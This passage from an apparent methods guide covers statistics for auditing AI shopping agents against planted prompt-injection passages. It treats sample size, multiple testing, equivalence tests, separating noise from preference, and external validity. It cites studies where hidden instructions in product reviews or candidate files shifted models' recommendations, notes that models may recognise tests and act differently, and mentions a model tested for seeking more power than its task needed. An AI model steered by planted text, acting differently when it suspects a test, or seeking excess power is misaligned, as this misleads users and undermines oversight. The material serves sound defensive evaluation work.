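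Neither method works well with a handful of scenarios. A sign-flip test, which Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to use for some outcomes, is safer. The evaluator calculates the average difference in each scenario, then reverses the signs of those averages in every possible combination and counts how often the overall difference is at least as large as the observed one. With five scenarios there are 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. More runs per scenario can't lower that limit, so the evaluator needs at least a sixth scenario to get below the usual 5% threshold.

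### Dividing a budget between scenarios and runs

If new scenarios take no effort to create, the best use of a fixed number of runs is one pair per scenario. The table shows different ways to divide the same 500 pairs across scenarios, using the variances from the example. The last column gives what Kaplan calls the minimum detectable drift, which is 2.8 standard errors (the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used earlier).

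| Scenarios | Pairs per scenario | Standard error (points) | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5.7 | 15.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

The first row is somewhat optimistic, since ten scenarios are too few for the normal approximation to work well.

Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend more tasks with fewer runs each. In their example with 400 runs, using 100 tasks instead of 10 reduces the standard error by 68%. However, their confidence interval formula treats all the runs as independent, which would hide most of that benefit.

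Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of scenarios needed when each has $R$ pairs. In the notation used here, with $\delta$ for the average effect, it is

$$S = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/R)}{\delta^2}$$

To detect the 10-point average effect in the example, the evaluator needs 103 scenarios with one pair each, 40 with five pairs or 32 with ten. (The first figure differs slightly from 108 because the two formulas use different approximations.) Even with unlimited runs per scenario, the evaluator needs at least 24 scenarios.

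In practice, a good scenario takes work, because someone has to save the pages, check the facts and make sure that several options are defensible. If preparing one costs $c_s$ and running one pair costs $c_r$, the best number of pairs per scenario, following Zhou and colleagues, is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \times \frac{c_s}{c_r}}$$

If a scenario in the example costs as much as 30 pairs of runs, $R^*$ is 10. A budget equal to the cost of 2,000 pairs then covers 50 scenarios with ten pairs each and gives a standard error of 2.8 points. The same budget would give a standard error of 4.5 points with one pair per scenario, or 3.6 points with 50 pairs per scenario.

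Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with two or three runs per problem, mainly to estimate the two variances. In their data, models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of problems, and even unlimited runs per problem would have narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 23%.

### The "Dice Roll" study of brand recommendations

Several studies of brand recommendations have used very few runs. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed five of his research group's studies, three of which had asked each question five times. He then simulated the smallest kind of audit, which asks one model one question under two conditions and compares the number of brands named in the answers.

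He measured the difference with Cliff's delta, the chance that an answer from one condition names more brands than an answer from the other, minus the chance that it names fewer. With five runs per condition, a standard rank-based test had only 15% to 19% power to detect a large difference (a delta of 0.474). Reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs for a large difference and at least 30 for a medium one.

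These figures are from the study's second version, which opens with a correction notice. The code behind the first version had replaced the real study data with the output of a synthetic data generator, and one analysis had used a field that counted the word "Research" in each answer. Żatuchin withdrew the fixed recommendations based on this work, such as 10 to 12 runs for a confirmatory study. He also replaced two earlier power figures for five runs, 0.44 and 0.23, because no code in the project calculated them.

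Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers and uses the method in a commercial product. He states that the company had no influence on the research. The new power figures are fairly easy to check because they come from a simulation with stated assumptions. He also tested them on another team's data, in which ChatGPT had answered a political questionnaire 100 times. On that data, the median power for large differences was 0.43 at five runs, which is higher than in the simulation but still poor.

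An evaluator shouldn't apply the figure of 15 to 25 runs to inclusion rates, because it is based on a count of brands, which contains more information than a yes or no, and on a very large effect (a delta of 0.474). Detecting a rise in the inclusion rate from 30% to 40% in one scenario takes about 356 runs of each version.

Five runs can be reliable enough to tell questions apart but have far too little power to detect what a planted passage does to one of them. Żatuchin put 250 different questions to three models and found that five runs had a reliability of 0.96 out of 1, because the number of brands mentioned varied so much from question to question. For five versions of one gift question put to Gemini, the reliability was 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52.

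He also found a faulty test when checking other teams' data. A regression meant to detect drift over time flagged 142 of 180 combinations of politically neutral questions and personas, while another test flagged none. The regression had treated each combination as a single cluster, which makes its standard errors unreliable.

### Several outcomes and a plan made in advance

An audit that measures choice, ranking, emphasis and omission has at least four chances of a false alarm. Holm's procedure limits the probability of any false alarm. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/$m$, the second with 0.05/($m$ − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Only the results before that one count as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The evaluator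 compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × $i/m$, finds the last one that doesn't exceed its threshold, and counts that result and every earlier one as significant.

| Outcome | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Omission | 0.015 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| Emphasis | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| Ranking | 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

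In this invented example, the first two results are significant under Holm's procedure and the first three under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm is the better choice when an evaluator will announce a vulnerability based on a single result. Benjamini-Hochberg suits exploratory work, such as a first screening of many sources, where a few false leads do little harm. Either way, the correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to all pairs of models by default so that users don't correct only for the comparisons they report.

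Correction also reduces power. With three equally important outcomes, the strictest Holm threshold is 0.0167, which raises the number of pairs needed in the earlier calculation from 359 to 479. A single main outcome named in advance can keep the usual 5% threshold, and only the others need correction.

Preregistration means publishing the audit plan before the first run. A useful plan includes the main outcome, the smallest effect worth detecting, the number of scenarios and runs, the rules for failed runs, the exact test and the rule for when to stop. Testing after each of five equal batches, and stopping as soon as a result is significant, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

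Field experimenters already publish plans like this. In an AEA RCT Registry entry (2022), researchers comparing unemployment specialists' responses to Czech and Roma names listed the four cells of the paired table and identified McNemar's test as appropriate for their data.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily published their hypotheses, exclusion rules and corrections before evaluating any model. Based on a power calculation, they increased the refusal test from 30 pairs to 50. They will report subgroups with fewer than 25 pairs but won't test them for significance. They also plan to run the study twice and accept a result only if it is significant both times. The second run reduces the risk of accepting a result caused by random variation in the answers, but it doesn't protect against an unrepresentative set of questions, since both runs use the same ones.

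### Claims of "no effect"

A non-significant result doesn't show that a passage is harmless. Suppose that 100 independent pairs include 24 gains and 20 losses. The estimated effect of 4 points is not significant under McNemar's test, but the 95% interval runs from −9 to 17 points, so the passage could have a large effect in the attacker's favour.

To support a claim of no effect, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. If the margin is 5 points, the test must reject both a true effect of +5 or more and one of −5 or less. Testing each at the 5% level is equivalent to requiring that the 90% interval lie entirely between −5 and +5. In the example, the interval runs from −7 to 15, so the evaluator cannot claim either an effect or no effect.

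Equivalence tests need many runs. If the true effect is zero, the number of independent pairs needed for 80% power with a margin of $\Delta$ is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,(g+l)}{\Delta^2}$$

With a base rate of 30% and independent draws, 42% of pairs are discordant, so a test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,440 pairs. If only 10% of pairs are discordant, about 340 pairs in total are enough.

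The margin should depend on the harm at stake. A 5-point change in which earbuds an agent recommends may be tolerable, but a 5-point drop in how often it mentions a safety recall probably is not. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but acknowledges that he had not formally fixed it before taking the measurements. A study with no agreed margin can still report the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, as he did, so readers can judge whether it is narrow enough. A planted control would also show whether the audit could have detected a real effect of that size.

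Even a successful equivalence test covers only the tested configuration. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, then tested whether it would take more resources or power than its task needed. With reasoning switched on, its rate of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower than that of the same model trained only on good advice. The 95% interval for the difference, −3.2 to +1.4, was within a 5-point margin. With reasoning switched off, the same model was 30 points worse.

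## When a change in variability looks like a change in preference

An audit with enough runs can establish that a planted passage raised a brand's inclusion rate, but not that it made the agent favour the brand. A passage that made the agent's judgments more erratic could have the same effect. A brand that rarely makes the list usually scores too low to be included, so larger random swings in its score would put it on the list more often. Heckman and Siegelman raised this problem for hiring studies in 1993, and it remains even when two applications are identical apart from the name.

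### The Heckman–Siegelman critique

Neumark sets out the argument for an ideal correspondence study, in which employers expect both groups to be equally productive on average:

1. An employer calls an applicant back if the applicant seems productive enough, so the decision depends on whether a score passes a threshold.
2. Part of the score comes from the qualifications on the résumé, which the researcher makes equal. The rest comes from qualities that the résumé does not reveal, such as reliability.
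3. Employers may believe that these hidden qualities vary more in one group, say among white applicants, even though the averages are the same.
4. If the résumés are weak, an applicant passes the threshold only with unusually good hidden qualities. These are more common in the more variable group, so white applicants get more callbacks.
5. If the résumés are strong, an applicant fails only with unusually bad hidden qualities. These too are more common in the more variable group, so Black applicants get more callbacks.

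An employer with no preference between the groups can therefore produce a gap in either direction, depending on how good the researcher made the résumés. The same mechanism can cancel out a real preference. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, concluded that audits can show discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists. Researchers can't easily tell the direction of the error because they don't see the real applicants employers compare with the résumés.

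Neumark's formulas make the problem explicit. Let $X^*$ be the level of qualifications on the résumés, $\beta$ the weight employers give them, $c$ the threshold and $\gamma$ any penalty or bonus for Black applicants. Let $\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations of the hidden qualities, which the model assumes are normally distributed. Then

$$P(\text{callback} \mid \text{white}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\beta X^* - c}{\sigma_W}\right)$$

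$$P(\text{callback} \mid \text{Black}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\beta X^* + \gamma - c}{\sigma_B}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If $\gamma$ is zero but the standard deviations differ, the two rates are equal only when the résumés sit exactly at the threshold.

### The same problem in an agent

For an agent, let $q$ be the average score it gives a brand and $c$ the score the brand needs to make the list. A passage may add an amount $\gamma$ to the average score, which is a change in preference. It may also change the standard deviation of the score from $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$, which is a change in noise:

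$$P_{\text{comparison}} = \Phi\left(\frac{q - c}{\sigma_0}\right) \qquad P_{\text{injected}} = \Phi\left(\frac{q + \gamma - c}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

The table shows what happens if the passage doubles the noise and adds nothing to the brand's average score.

| Brand's average score, in standard deviations from the cut-off | Inclusion rate before | Inclusion rate with doubled noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 below | 2% | 16% |
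| 1 below | 16% | 31% |
| At the cut-off | 50% | 50% |
| 1 above | 84% | 69% |
| 2 above | 98% | 84% |

More noise moves every rate towards 50% and less noise moves it away, but a change in noise cannot move a rate from one side of 50% to the other.

In hiring studies, the source of randomness is not obvious. Neumark points out that if all employers saw the same résumé and reasoned the same way, they would all make the same decision, so he has to assume that they differ in what they need or make errors of judgment. With an agent, one source is clear, because the model samples its words. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that ordinary sampling of one token is mathematically the same as adding random noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. The temperature sets the amount of noise. The noise is not quite normally distributed,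 but the same logic applies.

A passage can shrink the differences between the model's scores, which affects its choices in the same way as raising the temperature, even though the passage can't change the temperature itself. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that choices between two options reveal only the gap in their scores divided by the noise. Halving the gap therefore produces the same choice rates as doubling the noise, and more runs of the same scenario cannot distinguish the two.

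Noise can also come from differences between scenarios. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fitted a model of this kind to 240 different dilemmas and argued that such a model still makes sense at temperature zero. The random part then represents unrecorded differences between the dilemmas.

The 50% limit holds when there are two options, or when the noise affects only the target brand and the cut-off stays fixed. If a passage made an agent's scores for all brands completely random, a top-two list would include each of nine brands 22% of the time. With less noise, the inclusion rate of a brand close behind the two leaders and well ahead of the rest could still rise above 22%.

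### Two changes in the earbud study

These formulas give different answers for two of the changes Paeng reported when one earbud review contained an added instruction. The calculation below, which is not Paeng's, applies the model to the published rates and assumes a fixed cut-off.

GPT-4o-mini's inclusion rate for the target brand rose from 17% to 40%. In the model, 17% puts the brand 0.95 standard deviations below the cut-off and 40% puts it 0.25 below. Noise alone could explain the rise if it had grown by a factor of

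$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0} = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.17)}{\Phi^{-1}(0.40)} = \frac{-0.954}{-0.253} \approx 3.8$$

Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 54% to 8%, which puts the brand's average score 1.41 standard deviations below the cut-off, down from 0.10 above it. A change in noise alone cannot move a rate across 50%, so if the statistical model is right, the passage must have lowered the brand's average score.

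The conclusion about Opus is less secure than it looks, because 54% is only 27 runs out of 50. The true rate could plausibly have been as low as 40%, and a fall from 40% to 8% could happen if noise shrank to less than a fifth of its former level. That would be a drastic change, so a weaker preference for the brand is still the better explanation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, noise would only have to shrink to a little under half its former level to explain the fall from 26% to 8%.

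For GPT-4o-mini, noise is a possible explanation but probably not the main one. A nearly fourfold increase is a lot to attribute to a short instruction in one of 40 documents. When Paeng combined the instruction with persuasive text, the model's rate reached 67%, and noise around a fixed cut-off can't raise a rate that far from a base of 17%. However, the combined version doesn't show what the instruction did alone.

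### Neumark's correction

Neumark's remedy is to send out résumés of different quality. If hidden qualities vary more in one group, they have more influence on that group's outcomes, and a better résumé makes less difference. The coefficient on $X$ is $\beta/\sigma_W$ for white applicants and $\beta/\sigma_B$ for Black applicants. If $\beta$ is the same for both groups, dividing the first estimate by the second gives $\sigma_B/\sigma_W$. Once this ratio is known, the remaining difference in callbacks gives $\gamma$.

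In practice, the researcher estimates all the parameters at once using a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes in which the amount of noise can differ between groups.

The method assumes that employers use a threshold and that the hidden qualities follow a known distribution, usually the normal. Its most contestable assumption is that some qualifications carry the same weight for both groups. This could fail in Kohler-Hausmann's example of the high school diploma, though a researcher can reduce that problem by giving both groups addresses in the same area. The assumption would also fail if employers discriminated only against highly educated Black applicants, and no choice of address would fix that.

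Researchers can partly check the assumption if the résumés vary in several ways. Extra noise should weaken the effects of experience, honours and language skills by the same factor, so if the factors differ, something other than noise has changed. Equal factors are consistent with the assumption but don't prove it, because unequal weights could happen to produce the same pattern.

Neumark applied the method to the résumé study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, which had used stronger and weaker applications for other reasons. Better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. This could mean employers gave Black applicants less credit for their qualifications. In Neumark's model, the weaker response instead reflects greater variability.

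On that reading, the ordinary estimate understated the discrimination. Correction increased the gap from 3.0 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6 points, depending on the sample and control variables. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 4 points. The hidden qualities appeared 15% to 37% more variable for Black applicants, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

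### Ten studies re-examined

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich applied the correction to ten earlier studies that had varied applicants' quality. The correction reduced the number of labour-market estimates that pointed to discrimination from all 13 to six. The table shows some of the results as percentage-point differences in callback rates.

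| Group and country | Ordinary estimate | Corrected estimate (standard error) | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern names, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Gay men, Cyprus | −41.0 | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Chinese names, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Pakistani names, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Turkish names, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
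| Malay applicants, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |

The seven findings that dropped out did so for different reasons. The Belgian estimate changed sign, and the data clearly rejected equal variability. The correction hardly moved the Pakistani estimate but raised its standard error from 0.9 to 7.8 points. Neumark and Rich accept this loss of precision to avoid bias.

The Malaysian result is doubtful. A ratio of 0.11 would mean that hidden qualities varied nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malays, and a model can produce such a figure when one of its assumptions fails. Neumark and Rich also mention other results from that study that don't fit the expected pattern.

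All seven estimates from rental housing still showed discrimination after correction. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords care mostly about whether a tenant can pay, which an application can show fairly completely. An employer has to guess at much more, so differences in variability can distort the result more.

### Varying price or rating in an agent audit

An evaluator can adapt the method by running both the injected and comparison versions of each scenario at several prices or star ratings for the target brand. In the following invented example, one passage doubles the noise and another raises the brand's average score by half a standard deviation, but both have the same effect at full price.

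| Price of the target brand | Comparison version | Passage that doubles the noise | Passage that raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| 10% off | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 20% off | 84% | 69% | 93% |

An audit at full price would report a rise of 15 points for both. With the other prices, the evaluator can convert each rate to a distance from the cut-off, $z = \Phi^{-1}(P)$, and compare how fast these distances change. In the comparison version, a 10% discount moves the brand up by 1 standard deviation. With the noisy passage it moves the brand up by 0.5, so the noise ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. Writing $r$ for that ratio, the change in preference is

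$$\gamma = r\,z_{\text{injected}} - z_{\text{comparison}}$$

At full price, this gives 2 × (−0.5) − (−1) = 0 for the noisy passage. For the other passage, $r$ is 1 and the result is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5. Since a 10% discount is worth 1 standard deviation, that passage helps the brand as much as a 5% discount.

An evaluator who uses price as a scale should look for the price at which a brand makes the list half the time, because that price depends on the brand's average score and is unaffected by noise. In the example, it is 10% below full price in the comparison version and with the noisy passage, but 5% below with the passage that raises the score. Searching instead for the price that restores the original 16% would be misleading. With the noisy passage, the evaluator would have to raise the price to 10% above full price, and might conclude that the passage had made the brand more attractive.

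The correction needs more runs than a simple comparison, as the hiring studies suggest. In this scenario, about 63 runs at each of the two outer prices in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the noise. Detecting a 30% increase would take about 310.

The assumption of equal weights is again the weak point, because a passage may change how much weight the agent gives to price. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that telling shopping agents to prioritize price made their choices respond much more sharply to it. If a planted passage had the same effect, the sharper response would look like less noise in the model. The effect of a passage with the claim that good sound is worth any price would look like more noise.

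Varying a second quality helps distinguish these cases. Suppose the passage halves the agent's response to price. If it also halves the response to star ratings, extra noise is a reasonable explanation. If the response to ratings is unchanged, the passage has probably changed what the agent values. The evaluator should choose qualities that the passage doesn't mention.

Price is also complicated because a model may treat a high price as a sign of quality, as Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge in their own audits. They also found that inclusion rates close to 100% distort a curve fitted to all the prices together, so it is better to choose prices at which the agent includes the brand in some runs but not others.

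An agent might choose almost at random even when one option is far better, for example after failing to read a page. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates the rate of such lapses separately from preferences and from the precision of ordinary choices. An evaluator can look for lapses by including one price so low, or so high, that the right choice is obvious.

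### How far apart the options should be

How large an effect a passage can appear to have depends on the gap in quality between the options. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* makes this a design principle of its benchmark, BiasRecBench, which covers reviewing papers, shopping and hiring. A wide gap can hide a model's weakness, but if the options are equally good, there is no right answer for the biasing text to steer the model away from.

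The benchmark therefore counts how many criteria each option meets and keeps the difference small. In the hiring tasks, the best candidate meets all three criteria (education, experience and skills), and the others normally meet two. The researchers then widened the gap from one criterion to two and tested GPT-4o again. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the best candidate before and after they added text to a weaker candidate.

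| Text added to a weaker candidate | Gap of one criterion | Gap of two criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to choose that candidate | 85% → 61.5% | 99% → 99% |
| Irrelevant remark | 85% → 71.5% | 98.5% → 98.5% |
| Endorsement by an authority | 85% → 73.5% | 98.5% → 99% |

An audit that used only the wide gap would have declared the model immune to all three.

The irrelevant remark is the most likely of these to act as pure noise, since it gives no reason to hire anyone. In the narrow-gap test, it raised the altered candidate's share of choices from 13% to 28%. Under the threshold model, noise alone would produce that rise only if the candidate's score became about 1.9 times as variable. The same increase in variability should have raised the candidate's share in the wide-gap test from 1% to about 11%, but it stayed at 1%. A fixed bonus to the score predicts about 4%, which is closer but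 still too high.

The benchmark's researchers did not make these predictions, and choosing among several candidates is more complicated than applying a single threshold. Still, the predictions suggest that the remark did more than add noise. It may have mattered only when the model had no clear reason to prefer another candidate.

An evaluator who mainly wants to detect favouritism can adjust the price gap between the target brand and one rival until the target wins about half of the comparison runs. Extra noise then leaves the rate at 50%, while a preference worth half a standard deviation raises it to 69%. Neither product needs to be the right answer, because the evaluator is comparing two versions rather than counting errors. This is simpler than testing a full set of prices, but it shows the effect only for closely matched products.

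### When the difference matters

For a user, it often doesn't matter whether a passage changed the agent's preferences or only made it less reliable. In the earlier recall example, the agent mentioned the warning in 90% of comparison runs. A passage that only doubled the noise in that decision would lower the rate to 74%, and more buyers would miss the warning even though the agent's preferences hadn't changed. The fall is an injected shift either way, so a company deciding whether its assistant is safe to release can use the total effect without any correction.

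The distinction matters when applying the result to other brands. Neumark argues that the part of a hiring gap due to variability is largely an artefact of sending out applicants within a narrow range of quality, whereas a penalty against a group would affect real applicants too. An agent audit can go wrong in the same way. If every target is a little-known brand that seldom makes the list, a passage that adds noise will seem to promote whichever brand it names, but the same passage would seem to suppress a market leader. An evaluator who has tested only one kind of brand should report that the inclusion rate changed, not that the agent came to prefer the brand.

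The distinction also affects which defences work. If the noise varies from run to run, a developer can reduce its effect by running the agent several times and taking the majority result. An option that the agent includes in 69% of single runs would appear in the majority result of nine runs about 89% of the time. But when a passage has pushed an option's rate below one half, as happened to the earbuds with Opus, taking a majority makes the option even less likely to appear.

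## Whether an audit result holds outside the audit

A sound audit can show that a planted passage changed what an agent recommended in the evaluator's scenarios. To conclude that the passage would also change what people buy, the evaluator has to assume that the agent behaves the same way outside the test, that the scenarios resemble real requests, and that people act on the agent's recommendations.

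### Whether the agent recognizes the test

An agent that recognizes a test may behave more carefully than it does for ordinary users. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, as part of a racial and gender bias audit that sent 40,726 requests to five models. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage.

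In each field they took 12 applications and added names that signal race and gender. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked groups of four. The groups came in four kinds:

| Group | Applications | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Identical | One for each of four races |
| Irrelevant detail | Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | All of the same race and gender |
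| Disguised | Different in quality | One for each of four races |
| Placebo | Different in quality | All of the same race and gender |

Each disguised group looked like an ordinary set of candidates. Across these groups, each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each place on the list, so Vohra and Ravikiran could still calculate the effect of race. The placebo groups followed the same plan, with arbitrary labels in place of race, and showed how large a gap could arise by chance.

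The models gave all four candidates the same rank in every transparent group. They also tied every group that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so we can't conclude from the ties that they hid a preference when race was obviously at issue. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a sensible answer when the applications are otherwise the same. All the evidence about preferences in ranking therefore came from the disguised groups, which the models never tied.

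None of the 36 comparisons Vohra and Ravikiran had planned (three fields, four demographic groups and three kinds of question) was significant after correction for multiple tests. Candidates listed first did rank higher, by 0.11 places on average (interval 0.03 to 0.18). That is about twice the largest demographic effect on ranking, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

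Vohra and Ravikiran measured recognition by opening a new session, showing each model a request it had received earlier and asking what the request was for. The results depended heavily on how they asked. The table shows how often the models called a request a test of fairness or bias.

| Request | Multiple choice | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent group | 100% | 89% |
| Irrelevant detail | 100% | 89% |
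| Disguised group | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo group | 74% | 5% |
| Single application | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

The models chose the same answer slightly more often for the placebo groups, which had no racial contrast, so the multiple-choice question probably suggested the answer. The 70% is therefore weak evidence that the disguise failed. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the two wordings as upper and lower bounds. Neither wording shows whether a model suspected a test while ranking, since it may identify one only when asked. The study also can't show that recognition caused the ties, because identical applications and recognizable tests always occurred together.

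An agent in a paired prompt-injection audit sees only one version per session, so it can't notice that the two versions differ by a single passage. The scenario may still look artificial, for example if it has five pages of equal length. Because both versions would look artificial, the audit would then measure the passage's effect on an agent that suspects a test. A planted passage that resembles those in published benchmarks is a worse problem because it raises suspicion only in the injected version. If the agent then ranks the promoted brand lower, the evaluator could mistake a reaction to being tested for the passage's ordinary effect.

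An evaluator can check whether the agent recognizes the test by asking it an open-ended question about the purpose of each scenario, and of some genuine user requests for comparison. If the agent calls 20% of the audit's scenarios tests, but also 18% of the genuine requests, it can barely tell them apart. To find out whether suspicion affects the result, the evaluator can tell the agent in a random half of the pairs that it is being tested. If the shift is much smaller in that half, the audit will probably underestimate the risk when an agent recognizes the test without being told. If the shift is similar in both halves, either suspicion has little effect or the agent suspected a test all along, so the evaluator needs both checks.

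Experiments on people have a similar weakness. An employer who gets several oddly similar applications within a month may become suspicious and answer all or none of them, which shrinks the measured gap. An agent without memory can't grow suspicious across runs, but a clue that the model recognizes can affect every run, whereas an employer who recognizes a study affects only a few observations.

Test conditions can also matter for reasons other than recognition. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly switched off the models' reasoning and asked for bare numbers. When they switched reasoning on for two models, a small rating advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, while the recognition rate hardly changed. An evaluator should therefore use the deployed agent's settings.

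### Average scenarios and real requests

Heckman objected that audits of employers measure discrimination by the average firm, while the marginal firm determines the level of discrimination in the market. Neumark (2018), in *Experimental Research on Labor Market Discrimination*, explains the argument with Gary Becker's model, in which some employers dislike hiring Black workers.

Suppose there are 1,000 similar jobs and 100 Black workers, and employers refuse to hire Black workers for 300 of the jobs. An audit of all the jobs would find discrimination in 30% of them. But in Becker's model, Black and white workers would still earn the same, because the other 700 jobs are more than enough for the 100 Black workers. Wages depend on the marginal employer, the last one needed for every Black worker to find a job, and here that employer doesn't discriminate.

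Neumark replies that when it takes time to find a job, even a minority of discriminating employers can lower the wages that other employers offer Black workers. Neumark also argues that if employers act on beliefs about group averages instead of dislike, there is no reason to expect market wages to be unaffected, and that refusing to hire someone because of race is illegal whatever happens to wages, so it is worth detecting for its own sake.

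The corresponding problem for an agent audit is that an average over the evaluator's scenarios is not an average over the requests people make. Evaluators have good reason to choose closely matched options, because a clear favourite can hide a vulnerability. Let $w_k$ be the share of real requests of kind $k$, $e_k$ the chance that the agent reads the planted passage while handling one, and $\tau_k$ the shift when it does. Then

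$$\text{average shift in use} = \sum_k w_k\,e_k\,\tau_k$$

Suppose that reading the passage shifts the agent's recommendations by 20 percentage points when the options are closely matched, as they are in 10% of requests, and by 1 point otherwise. An audit that used only closely matched options and always had the agent read the passage would measure a 20-point shift. Across all requests, the average shift would be 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 points if the agent always read the passage, and about 0.03 points if it read the passage in one request out of a hundred.

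The small average could also understate the shift that users face. Job seekers can avoid employers who discriminate, but a seller who plants text will aim it at the requests where it works best. The people who make those requests face a shift much closer to the 20-point one. Kline and Walters found a similar pattern in hiring, with little discrimination at most jobs and heavy discrimination at a few. An evaluator should therefore report the shift for each kind of request as well as the average. Because a kind of request can look vulnerable by luck, the evaluator can use half of the scenarios to pick the worst kind and the other half to estimate its shift.

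A company can draw scenarios from its own assistant's logs, but outsiders need another source. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took shopping questions from two public collections of chatbot conversations. A language model flagged likely requests for commercial advice, and annotators confirmed 2,528 of the 2,839 they labelled. For their audit, the researchers kept 117 questions about physical products and left the users' spelling unchanged.

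This gives an evaluator realistic wording, since the typical question was only eight words long. It doesn't provide the weights $w_k$, because the people in these collections lean towards technology and nobody checked the conversations the model had not selected. The researchers also removed very specific questions and those tied to a place. Better data may become available in Europe, where the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The designation brings duties on independent audits and researchers' access to data.

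### Programming interfaces and live search

Most evaluators access a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests and fix the settings. Consumers use a website or app, where the provider may choose a different model, search system or set of instructions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the ChatGPT and Gemini websites each of 117 questions three times, and sent the same question to the matching API as soon as each answer arrived. They then calculated what share of the web domains displayed as sources in either answer appeared in both.

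| Answers compared | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Website and API | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Two requests to the website | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| Two requests to the API | 37.9% | 43.0% |

Even two requests to the same website shared fewer than a third of their domains, so much of the disagreement between website and API is ordinary variation. But the overlap between website and API was only about half as large. Manufacturers' sites such as nvidia.com also appeared more often through ChatGPT's API, and technology magazines more often on its website. An audit through the API might therefore overstate how often ChatGPT's users encounter text planted by a manufacturer.

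The researchers compared only the sources from the website and the API, so the study doesn't show how much the recommendations differed. They also couldn't confirm that the ChatGPT website and API used the same model. Even if an agent finds different pages on the website than through the API, it may react to a given page in the same way. An evaluator can reasonably run the main audit through the API and repeat a small part of it on the consumer product, for example by uploading the saved pages, but the agent may trust a file from the user more than a search result.

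Using saved pages keeps the two versions comparable, but this measures only what happens once the passage is within the agent's reach, and a live search might never find it. A single search can also miss sources that repeated searches would return. On the ChatGPT website, the average number of different domains displayed for a question rose from 2.65 after one request to 5.56 after three. The evaluator should save the results of several searches and check how often live searches return the original, unaltered page.

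Counting citations would underestimate the chance that the agent reads the page in live use. Searches through ChatGPT's API returned an average of 37 pages per request, and the answers cited about three. An uncited page may still have influenced the answer, although the data can't show whether any did. Suppose live searches return the page in 20% of requests, the agent cites it in 4%, and the audit with saved pages found a shift of 20 points when the agent read it. If that shift also holds in live use, the average shift across all requests is between 0.8 and 4 points.

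### From a recommendation to a decision

Hiring studies that measure only callbacks can miss discrimination in job offers. Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2020), in *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination*, combined 12 experiments that continued as far as job offers. Majority applicants received 53% more callbacks than comparable minority applicants, and 145% more offers. Dividing 2.45 by 1.53 suggests that they were about 60% more likely to turn a callback into an offer. The additional discrimination after the callback was only weakly correlated with discrimination before it ($r$ = 0.21), so a callback gap poorly predicts later discrimination.

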